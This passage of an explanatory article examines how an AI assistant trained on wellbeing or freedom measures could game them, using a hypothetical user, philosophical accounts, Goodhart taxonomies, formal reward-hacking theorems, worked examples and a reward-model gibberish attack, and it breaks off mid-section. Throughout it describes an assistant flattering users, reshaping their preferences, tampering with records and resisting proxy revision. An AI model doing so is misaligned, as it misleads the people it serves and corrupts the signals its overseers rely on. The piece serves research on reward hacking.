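# How an AI could game measures of human wellbeing and freedom

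## What would an AI measure if asked to increase wellbeing or freedom?

Developers train an AI system by giving it a number to raise. For a chess program, the number is easy to choose because every game has a result. Human wellbeing and freedom have no such result, so a developer who wants an AI to increase them has to choose a measurable substitute, such as a questionnaire score or a count of the choices open to a person. The AI may then game the measure, which means raising the number in ways that do nothing for the person.

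Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and sends every user a short life-satisfaction questionnaire on the first of each month. It averages the answers and trains the assistant to raise the average. One user, Ruth, works nights, owes money and has drifted away from her friends. In March she scores 14 out of 35. The assistant could help her find a day job and agree a repayment plan with her bank, and in April she might score 21. She might also score 21 if the assistant spent March persuading her that people in her position expect too much, or if it did nothing all month and gave her a well-judged compliment ten minutes before the questionnaire arrived. The training procedure would reward all three equally because it uses only the scores.

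Ruth's company is imaginary, but researchers have proposed training on later reports. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that makers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) should offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing, because current training mostly rewards whatever pleases users immediately. They propose asking consenting users how things are going days or weeks later. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and then to train it where researchers have validated them. They are more cautious than Ruth's company about the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which they recommend for evaluation across a whole study.

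### Target, proxy measure and reward

The *target* is what the company actually wants, which is for Ruth's life to go better or, if it cares about freedom, for her to be freer. The *proxy measure* is what the company can record and uses in place of the target, in this case her questionnaire score. The *reward* is the number that the training procedure feeds back to the system, and training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is often the same as the proxy measure, but a developer may build it from several proxies or from a prediction of one. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy measure in ways that leave the target unchanged or make it worse.

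That definition doesn't require intent. An assistant that started giving compliments by chance, and kept giving them because training reinforced the habit, has still hacked its reward.

Anderson and colleagues explain why developers use engagement, perceived helpfulness or emotional resonance as proxies. Training needs many signals soon after each response, but the outcomes that matter in a life arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. The worry that a measure loses its value once someone optimises it is known as Goodhart's law.

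Whether a gain counts as a hack depends on the target, and people disagree about the target.

### What wellbeing might be

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the usual division into three accounts but warns that this can hide other ways of dividing the subject.

Hedonism identifies wellbeing with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, an experience counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists adopted this account largely because they can observe choices but not pleasure or pain. Objective list theories hold that some things that are not merely pleasure or satisfied desire, such as knowledge or friendship, are good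 for a person. Critics find these lists élitist because they can include things the person neither enjoys nor wants. But a list can include autonomy, and believing that something is good for people does not commit anyone to forcing it on them.

Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how accounts of wellbeing differ. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value for the rest of your life, and you would never know you were on it. Simple hedonism implies that you should plug in. A desire theorist can object that you wanted to write a great novel, and on the machine you only seem to write one. Hedonists can reasonably reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine may itself be a habit that increases pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled and regards quickly dismissing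 hedonism on this ground as unsound.

Derek Parfit described a case that is a problem for desire theories of wellbeing. A free and unlimited drug gives no pleasure but creates, every morning, a very strong desire for another dose. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict's wellbeing is very high. An assistant could raise a person's total in the same way, by creating wants and then meeting them. One repair gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, which solves the problem for an addict who would rather not be one. It works less well for an orphan raised in a monastery who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Another repair counts only the desires a person would have if fully informed, but no questionnaire can record those.

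If the assistant made Ruth feel wonderful about her life without changing it, and the feeling lasted, a simple hedonist would have to call that a success, while a desire theorist would ask whether she still wanted the day job.

### What freedom might be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom is roughly the ability to act without constraint and with the means to carry out one's desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are one's own. Someone who asks an AI to make people freer presumably wants both. The two fall under a broader notion of autonomy, governing one's own life, which has three components.

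*Options* come from the world outside the person. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him and his mind works well, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall adds a subtler case, in which someone always gets what they would have chosen but has no control over getting it. Life with a sufficiently attentive assistant is much like this. Such a life may be very satisfying, but it still lacks something.

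*Self-government* means choosing for one's own reasons. Theories of it usually ask for competence (rational thought, self-control) and for authenticity, often understood as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. The awkward point is that manipulation, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, can reach the endorsement too. A manipulated person may look over their desires and sincerely approve of every one. (Where manipulation begins is itself in dispute.)

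*Independence of another's will* is the central concern of the republican tradition in political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave who learns to read his master's moods and keep him pleased. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave becomes freer as he gets better at this. Republicans reject that conclusion because the master can still interfere whenever he likes. They think freeing the slave requires reducing the master's power, however kind the master is. Critics answer that this is just security against interference, described more obscurely. Republicans reply that a slave with a reliably benevolent master would have that security but would still have a master.

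Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of wellbeing, and on that view a complete measure of wellbeing would include it. In practice, though, a person's reported wellbeing can rise while their autonomy falls. For example, Ruth might report a happier year if the assistant ran her life for her.

### The instruments

No instrument measures a whole account. The table matches seven candidates with the account or component that each fits best.

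| Instrument | What it records | What it fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about one's life | Desires about life as a whole | Mood, loneliness, the truth of the beliefs behind the judgement |
| Mood sampled through the day | Feelings at each prompt | Hedonism | What causes the feelings |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Approval of one response | Present desires | Whatever happens after the conversation |
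| Retention | Whether a user comes back | Desires as choices reveal them | Why the user comes back |
| Scales of felt autonomy | A sense of being in charge | Self-government | Real options, other people's power |
| Counts of options | Number and variety of available choices | Options | Their worth to this person |
| Formulas for power | How far a person's actions can change the future | Options | The person's own reasons, independence |

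The Satisfaction with Life Scale is the best established of these. It takes about a minute, according to *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, a University of Illinois page from the laboratory where it originated. People rate five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7, with no time frame, and the ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. The scale fits hedonism badly, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists who use such scores often assume something like it. One statement compares the person's life with their ideal, which is closer to asking whether they have got what they want. *The Satisfaction With Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) presents it as a narrow instrument that does not measure positive mood or loneliness, so no item would cover Ruth losing her last friend.

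The scale's good statistical record offers limited protection against gaming. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* gives a reliability coefficient of 0.83 from one study, where 1 would mean that the five answers move together perfectly. This suggests that random error is low. But if an assistant talked someone into contentment, all five answers would presumably rise together, and the coefficient would be as high as before.

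To measure mood, a researcher can prompt people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. The average over enough prompts comes close to Bentham's sum of intensity and duration. The OECD (2025), whose guidelines many statistical offices consult, treats mood, life evaluation and a sense of meaning as distinct components of subjective wellbeing, so a gain in one need not bring a gain in another. The result also depends on which feeling the prompt asks about. Anderson and colleagues mention a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy at once, and an athlete whose discomfort in the gym comes with pride and joy. Either person's answers would be very different if the prompt asked about pain rather than happiness.

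Objective list theories are the hardest to match with an existing measure. The closest is probably the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire that covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion. It still relies on what people report about their relationships. A developer could instead record how often people see friends or how long they sleep, but would then have to decide what belongs on the list.

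Thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect, available immediately and already usable in training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. But a single rating misses effects that appear over time. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer is fine on its own, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. Sharma and colleagues also found, in feedback from users of the Claude assistant, above-average approval for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured potential because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person went on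 to do, and they acknowledge that some users may want to defer.

Retention measures users' behaviour rather than their ratings. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent, but pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Returning is often such a sign, but Parfit's addict also returns every morning for the drug, and a user whose problem has gone away may have no reason to come back.

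An AI could measure freedom with questionnaires that ask people how far they feel in control of their lives, but people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that the sense of agency can be manipulated, and that AI could play a growing part in causing people's actions while they still feel that those actions are their own. Wall gives a smaller example, in which you deliberate carefully among several options and pick the only one that was ever available. A questionnaire about felt autonomy would score that choice as high as one where the other options were also available.

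An AI could measure freedom by counting people's options, without asking about their feelings. Wall considers a score that adds up the number and variety of a person's options with suitable weights, but rejects the maxim that more is better. One reason is that people lead their lives partly by closing off options, as when they marry. Another is that some options entice people away from the lives they want, like the sirens' song in the story of Ulysses. A higher count can also leave someone worse off. If a farmer who has built his life around a family farm were given ten new careers in exchange for it, he would have more options but lose the one he needed.

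Formulas for power compute how much a person could do. The best known is empowerment, a formal measure of how much an agent's actions can affect the future state of the world. Mitelut and colleagues propose another formal account of agency, and argue that AI systems should increasingly carry out the evaluation because humans cannot foresee the effects well enough. They may be right about human foresight, but AI systems would then be scoring human agency when the score is supposed to be a check on their own conduct.

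### From a life to a reward

Several steps connect Ruth's life to the assistant's reward. Each step depends on the one before it and also on some other influence, and that other influence makes gaming possible.

1. **Circumstances.** Ruth's job, debts, health, friends and real options.
2. **Feelings and wants.** These depend on her circumstances, but also on what she expects, whom she compares herself with and what she has come to want.
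3. **The answer.** This depends on her feelings and wants, and on the wording of the question, its timing and what she thinks the asker hopes to hear.
4. **The stored record.** This depends on her answer and on the software that saves it.
5. **The average.** This depends on the records and on whose records go in.
6. **The reward.** This depends on the average and on the formula or model that turns it into a training signal.

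Real help changes the first step and affects the reward through all the others. But each later step can also change when the first does not. The average is the simplest example. If nine users score 25 and one scores 5, the mean is 23. If the user who scored 5 stops answering, the mean rises to 25, although nobody's life has changed. The company also may not want to wait a month for answers. Anderson and colleagues describe models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, so that training can use the prediction. An assistant could then learn to produce conversations that the predictor scores highly, regardless of how Ruth would have answered.

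People disagree about the second step. A treatment that lifts someone's depression works on feelings, and nobody would call it gaming. Depression does seem to be part of a person's health, and so one of their circumstances, but that doesn't settle the matter for hedonists, who regard feelings as the target and any lasting improvement in them as real help. People also disagree about changes in what a person wants, called *preference shifts*, because growing up involves many of them. The disagreement ends at the third step. Under every account of wellbeing, a better answer from an equally miserable person is no improvement, and neither is an altered database entry. The altered entry is a case of *measurement tampering*, which means changing the report, sensor or record instead of the thing it should show.

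Other measures involve fewer steps. A thumbs-up comes seconds after the response, usually before Ruth's circumstances have had time to change. Retention uses her behaviour in place of her answer. Counts of options and formulas for power can leave out both her feelings and her answer, relying instead on a list or model of what her circumstances allow her to do. Flattery cannot directly change these measures. But because nobody asks Ruth anything, she has no chance to object if the model includes options she does not have.

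## Why does optimising a measure separate it from what it measures?

Goodhart's law is a warning against trying to improve people's lives by raising a life-satisfaction score, even though the score may follow their lives quite closely before anyone trains an AI on it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who claimed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

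In AI, *optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for a higher score, and over how wide a range of actions. A company applies very little of it by comparing two assistants and keeping the one that scores higher, but a great deal by training one assistant on millions of scored conversations.

### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

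**Regressional.** A score is the target plus some error, so anyone who picks high scores also picks large errors. Suppose the company tests fifty versions of its assistant and keeps the one whose users report the highest satisfaction. That version is probably good, but it is probably also lucky. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has a reliability of 0.83, as noted earlier, so roughly 17% of the variation between people's scores is random error. If someone scores 10 points above average, the best estimate is that they are really about 8.3 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as the easiest of the four to beat, since one can discount high scores in advance.

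**Extremal error** can occur because a link that holds in the ordinary range may fail outside it. The company might find that, among people who talk to the assistant for up to half an hour a day, those who talk more are more satisfied. It then trains the assistant to get people to talk more, and some users reach five hours a day. Nobody in the original data talked for that long, and at that level the conversation is replacing sleep and time with friends. This is harder to anticipate than regressional error because the original data contain no sign of it.

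The **causal** form occurs when two things go together and someone changes one, expecting the other to follow, but it doesn't. Contented people may write cheerful messages, but an assistant that rewords Ruth's messages to sound cheerful doesn't make her more contented. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives an example from chatbots. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, may learn to favour length. Training a chatbot against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. In the extreme case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the number directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

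In the **adversarial** variant, someone with other goals exploits the measure. If a health service paid companies according to their users' average satisfaction, the companies would have a reason to drop depressed users. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also tell the (supposedly historical) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An AI system that a company rewards for a score can exploit the measure in a similar way.

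A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair. For wellbeing, the paper's most important distinction is between selecting and intervening. Regressional and extremal failures can happen even when a company only chooses among finished assistants. An assistant that talks to Ruth every day is intervening in her life, so it can produce causal failures as well.

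Pushing a measure further can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of the law, and proves that the difference depends on the tails of the error, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Where huge errors are rare but possible, a search for the highest scores tends to find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the harmful form is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, though this claim about likelihood is more contestable than the mathematics behind it.

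### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A *policy* is a rule for how a system acts in each situation, and a stochastic policy may leave some choices to chance. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

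*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a developer can raise it by any route without lowering the true reward.

A proxy can leave out something its designer values and still be unhackable, meaning that it never scores a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares about each equally. If the owner rewards it for cleaning only two of the rooms, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards it for cleaning only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the reward is higher for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

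Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies. On that set, an unhackable pair of rewards is always one of two uninteresting kinds: either both rewards rank every policy identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. A small example shows why chance makes the condition so strict. Suppose an assistant can treat Ruth in three ways, with these values:

| Treatment | True value | Proxy value |
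|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 10 | 10 |
| Company | 6 | 2 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0 |

The proxy puts the treatments in the right order, but it can still misrank assistants that choose between them at random. One assistant always offers company, and another tosses a coin to choose between practical help and flattery. Company has a true value of 6 and a proxy score of 2, while the coin toss averages 5 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy, although Ruth would on average be worse off with it. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to get the spacing between outcomes right as well as the order. There is no guarantee, on any wellbeing questionnaire, that moving from 10 to 15 matters as much to a person's life as moving from 25 to 30.

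The theorem allows for unhackable proxies when the system has fewer policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two really differ in behaviour, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. In the finite environments they study, this result covers the set of all policies that leave nothing to chance. For example, an assistant that could only give Ruth one of the three pure treatments could not hack the proxy in the table.

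The theorem still applies if a developer considers only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, because both sets leave the action probabilities some room to vary freely. The proof that an unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies doesn't help a developer find one without knowing the true reward.

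A hackable proxy may also never be hacked, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, however unlikely the system is to find it. The definition counts harmless cases too. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get a low proxy score for it, which would make the proxy hackable without being a practical concern. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". A developer can conclude from it that there is no general guarantee against hacking, but not how often things will go wrong or how badly.

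### What the measure leaves out

The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen because cleaning the attic took nothing away from the kitchen. The things that matter in a person's life usually compete, if only for time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when there is such competition.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising it. Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The designers leave community wellbeing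 out of the proxy because it is extremely hard to measure, and they also leave out diversity.

Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two attributes at 6.4, a total of about 18.8. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy keeps rising past that point, and reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. By then the total has fallen to about 14.1.

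The general theorem gives a worse result. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough drives overall value below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. The first condition is that increasing any attribute far enough must eventually lead to something impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit brings less benefit or requires giving up more of everything else. The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

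Part of the model fits Ruth's case well. The Satisfaction with Life Scale has no item about loneliness, and her free evenings are limited, so an assistant that filled them with pleasant conversation could raise her score while leaving her less time for friends. The prediction of unlimited loss fits less well, since her number of friends can't drop below zero. The model also leaves out attributes that support each other. If better sleep is the easiest way to raise Ruth's satisfaction, an assistant trained on satisfaction will improve her sleep even if nobody mentions it. The theorem applies once the easy joint gains have run out and improving one good thing means giving up some of another.

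A measure that includes everything people value can still fail if it gives those things the wrong weights. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) found the theorem insightful but objected that it considers too few kinds of proxy, because a proxy could respond to every attribute and merely be simpler than what people value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found that they can fail too. They describe a restaurant whose AI manager optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. If the manager trades one against the other at the wrong rate, it can end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. Similarly, if a company added time with friends to Ruth's score but gave it too little weight, Ruth could still lose nearly all of that time.

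Such a proxy exists whenever the frontier of possible outcomes (the points where no attribute can rise unless another falls) includes an outcome that people rate very low. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. Some proxies in their proofs are quite artificial, such as one that agrees with human values except for a thin spike at the worst possible state.

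### Three ways to treat a user

The theorems concern what can happen in the limit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) illustrates what can happen before that limit is reached. In its example, a language model has three possible outputs, which can also be read as three ways to treat a user. At baseline, an assistant gives practical help in 49% of conversations, general sympathy in another 49% and flattery in 2%. Practical help has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.62; general sympathy has a true quality of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.48; and flattery has a true quality of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0.64.

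Gans builds the proxy reward as 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, on which flattery scores 1.0 and practical help only 0.2. The proxy therefore overrates flattery, but the assistant hardly ever flatters at this stage. Across baseline conversations, the proxy correlates strongly with true quality, at about 0.88.

Training changes how often the assistant uses each treatment. The standard formula multiplies each baseline share by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the shares so they add to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans works out the baseline and the limit, and the formula gives the values in between.

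| λ | Practical help | Sympathy | Flattery | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as λ approaches 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

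Mild optimisation helps users a lot, mostly by replacing sympathy with practical help. Practical help earns 0.14 more reward than sympathy, so even weak optimisation favours it. Flattery earns only 0.02 more than practical help, and that difference starts to matter only when λ is small. By then the assistant offers almost no sympathy, so it can increase its reward only by flattering people more. Below a λ of about 0.008, users are worse off than if the assistant had not been trained.

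The proxy column rises all the way down the table, so a company that looked only at its own reward would see steady progress and would not know when it should have stopped.

### Curves from trained systems

Trained systems have shown the same pattern. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty proxies in nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five but not in the other four.

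Gao and colleagues studied the problem in language models by training against a proxy reward model and checking the results with a separate "gold" score that stood in for the true reward. The gold score declined as the model moved away from its starting point, predictably enough for them to fit scaling laws to it. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for models that could.

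More recent work shows how far a harder search can separate a reward model's score from the quality of the text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find text that would score highly on a reward model that ranked first at the time on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They put no limit on how far the text could depart from normal language, and the result was gibberish to any human reader. In the more successful of two versions, it scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for reference answers written by GPT-5, and all 800 samples beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings of text scored only about −3.4, which shows that the high scores depended on optimisation and not on strangeness alone.

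This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary training does not normally produce gibberish. It is still a fair warning about benchmarks, because the reward model had ranked first on the kind of text people usually write and yet failed on text that someone had optimised against it.

### When the measuring instrument is a person

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The flaw is constant, and the wind cannot change how the gauge turns wind speed into a reading. A life-satisfaction score, however, depends on a person's judgement, which an AI assistant regularly influences in its ordinary work.

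A developer can forbid a system to touch a sensor, but can't forbid an assistant to affect how Ruth feels or what she expects without also forbidding good help. Skalse and colleagues note that the line between tampering with a reward signal and other kinds of reward hacking is imprecise even in the formal theory. The line is harder to draw with a person, because the same conversation may both improve Ruth's life and change how she judges it.

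Influence can also make the errors larger. In an ordinary survey the random errors are modest, such as when Ruth has had a bad night or misreads a question. Few miserable people give themselves 35 out of 35. An assistant that could talk them into doing so would create errors that no ordinary sample contains, and the work on tails suggests that large, rare errors are the dangerous ones.

The theorems also all assume that the true reward stays the same, which may not hold under a desire theory of wellbeing. If Ruth wanted a day job in March, and by April the assistant has persuaded her that she prefers working nights, her life in April has one value by her March desires and another by her April desires. The definition of hackability requires a single true ranking, but it doesn't specify which set of desires should determine that ranking.

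Unlike a gauge, a person can notice what is happening and complain. But asking Ruth whether her score is accurate relies on the same judgment that produced the score. If the assistant has changed how she sees her life, it has probably also changed how she sees the score.

### Staying near known behaviour

If harm comes from strong optimisation, one reply is to optimise less. The formula in the worked example already includes a way to do this. It is the exact solution to the problem of maximising

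average reward − λ × KL(new policy, baseline policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. So λ is the price the system pays for leaving its baseline behaviour. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly include such a penalty, and Gans recommends a larger λ as a precaution when the reward may be wrong. A developer could put the same kind of limit on a formula for human power. In the example it works very well: at λ = 0.035 average quality is 0.862, higher than at baseline and more than twice what unlimited optimisation leaves.

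A *quantilizer*, which Skalse and colleagues and Cross and colleagues both mention as an alternative, applies a different limit. It ranks the baseline actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. If the assistant picked from the top half of its baseline conversations, flattery would rise from 2% to 4% of conversations and the rest would be practical help, for an average quality of 0.88. Picking from a smaller fraction is more dangerous, because flattery would make up 20% of conversations if the assistant picked from the top tenth and all of them if it picked from the top fiftieth.

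Both methods rely on the hack being rare at baseline. Suppose the assistant had learned from people who often flatter each other, so that the baseline was 40% practical help, 40% sympathy and 20% flattery. Average quality would start at 0.68. Setting λ to 0.035, previously the best value, would lower it to about 0.66, and no value of λ would raise it much above 0.70. A penalty for departing from known behaviour does little to correct faults already present in that behaviour. This matters for wellbeing because compliments and easy reassurance, unlike gibberish, are common in human conversation.

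The penalty also limits good behaviour that is rare at baseline. The formula uses only baseline shares and rewards, so λ = 0.035 would have kept the 2% treatment to 6.6% of conversations even if it had been the best one for users. An assistant that might have discovered an unusually effective way to help people out of debt would mostly keep doing what it did before.

Someone then has to choose λ. The best value depends on true quality, which the company cannot see, and the proxy does not show where true quality peaks. To find that point, the company needs a *held-out measure*, a measure of the target that is never used in training or selection. If the company tries many values of λ and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out measure, it has started to optimise that measure too.

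A penalty on a system's average departure from its baseline can also fail outright. Kwa and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), concluded that a KL penalty does not fix a reward whose errors are heavy-tailed. If a few outputs mistakenly receive enormous scores, a system can earn a high average reward by producing them only occasionally, which keeps it close to its baseline without making it any more useful.

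Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead consider limiting the machine's effects on the world. If it leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, gains on a well-chosen proxy are real gains. But it must then protect many things that nobody has listed, which they expect to remain difficult. They also consider letting a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing, the person always chooses the attributes that currently matter most, and the world changes slowly compared with the person's reactions. Friendships can take years to fade, so the intervals would have to be short and the assistant's influence slow. The machine must also not interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy. If that person is Ruth, the assistant may already have influenced what she thinks matters most.

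## How could a wellbeing score rise while a life gets no better?

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic reward for far more intelligent machines. Hibbard wrote that machines with this reward would want people to be happy, "which is the emotion we call love".

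Ruth's assistant has the same kind of reward, and a change at any step between her circumstances and that reward can raise it. Hibbard's critics, and eventually Hibbard himself, identified several such changes.

### Producing the feeling directly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard that a drug causing euphoria or enormous numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. He later asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

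Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered that the machine could easily tell a smiley from a human smile but might still count both as smiles. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats are consistent with the concept "smiling human", but also with a concept that includes anything smile-shaped, and nothing in the set rules out either one. His second argument grants that the machine has learned exactly what people mean by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. When Yudkowsky restated the case for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he stressed that the early period would look like experimental confirmation that the method worked.

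Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. But the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers on a leading reward model shows that a recogniser can do well on ordinary examples and still fail on ones optimised against it. The second argument doesn't depend on the recogniser.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who gives an AI happiness as its final goal, and says that freedom would raise similar issues. He uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where an AI achieves the stated goal in a way its makers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, follows the argument through several attempts to fix the goal. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles. If the programmers rule this out, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those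 muscles. If they change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that pleases its sponsor for a long time by being helpful and making money, until it becomes clever enough to think of the electrodes.

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, argues that such a clever system would know what its makers meant but would still have the smile as its goal. This assumes a system with one literal goal, and commenters on the guide reasonably objected that a sensibly designed mind would have many goals and settle for good enough. But Ruth's case doesn't require a single literal goal. If a company rewards a score, training reinforces whatever raised it, whether or not the assistant understands what the company wanted.

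A chat assistant can be charming company for Ruth every night from eleven until one. She would enjoy those hours, and a mood survey would record a real improvement, but her debts would stay the same. She might notice that the feeling fades soon after she logs off, or that she has stopped opening letters from the bank.

Whether this is gaming depends on what one thinks of the experience machine. Nozick introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and gave three reasons for staying off it. People want to do things, not just feel as if they had. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank isn't any particular kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Hedonists reply that a produced pleasure is as real as any other, and that people who refuse it may only be attached to the lives they already have. Felipe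 De Brigard tested the second claim in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they were already on such a machine and could leave for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, close to half preferred to stay, which is hard to explain if contact with reality matters to people as much as Nozick thought.

Someone who values things besides pleasure can accept that the pleasure is real and still think the life has got worse. Neth gives a toy example in which maximising happiness drives out beauty, much as the recommendation feed's proxy drove out community wellbeing.

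Ruth also differs from Nozick's customer in that she agreed only to fill in a questionnaire, while the customer knows what the machine does and chooses whether to use it.

### Lowering aspirations

A life-satisfaction score depends partly on what a person compares their life with. Suppose that Ruth's score, on a simpler scale than the real one, is

score = 5 + (life − aspiration),

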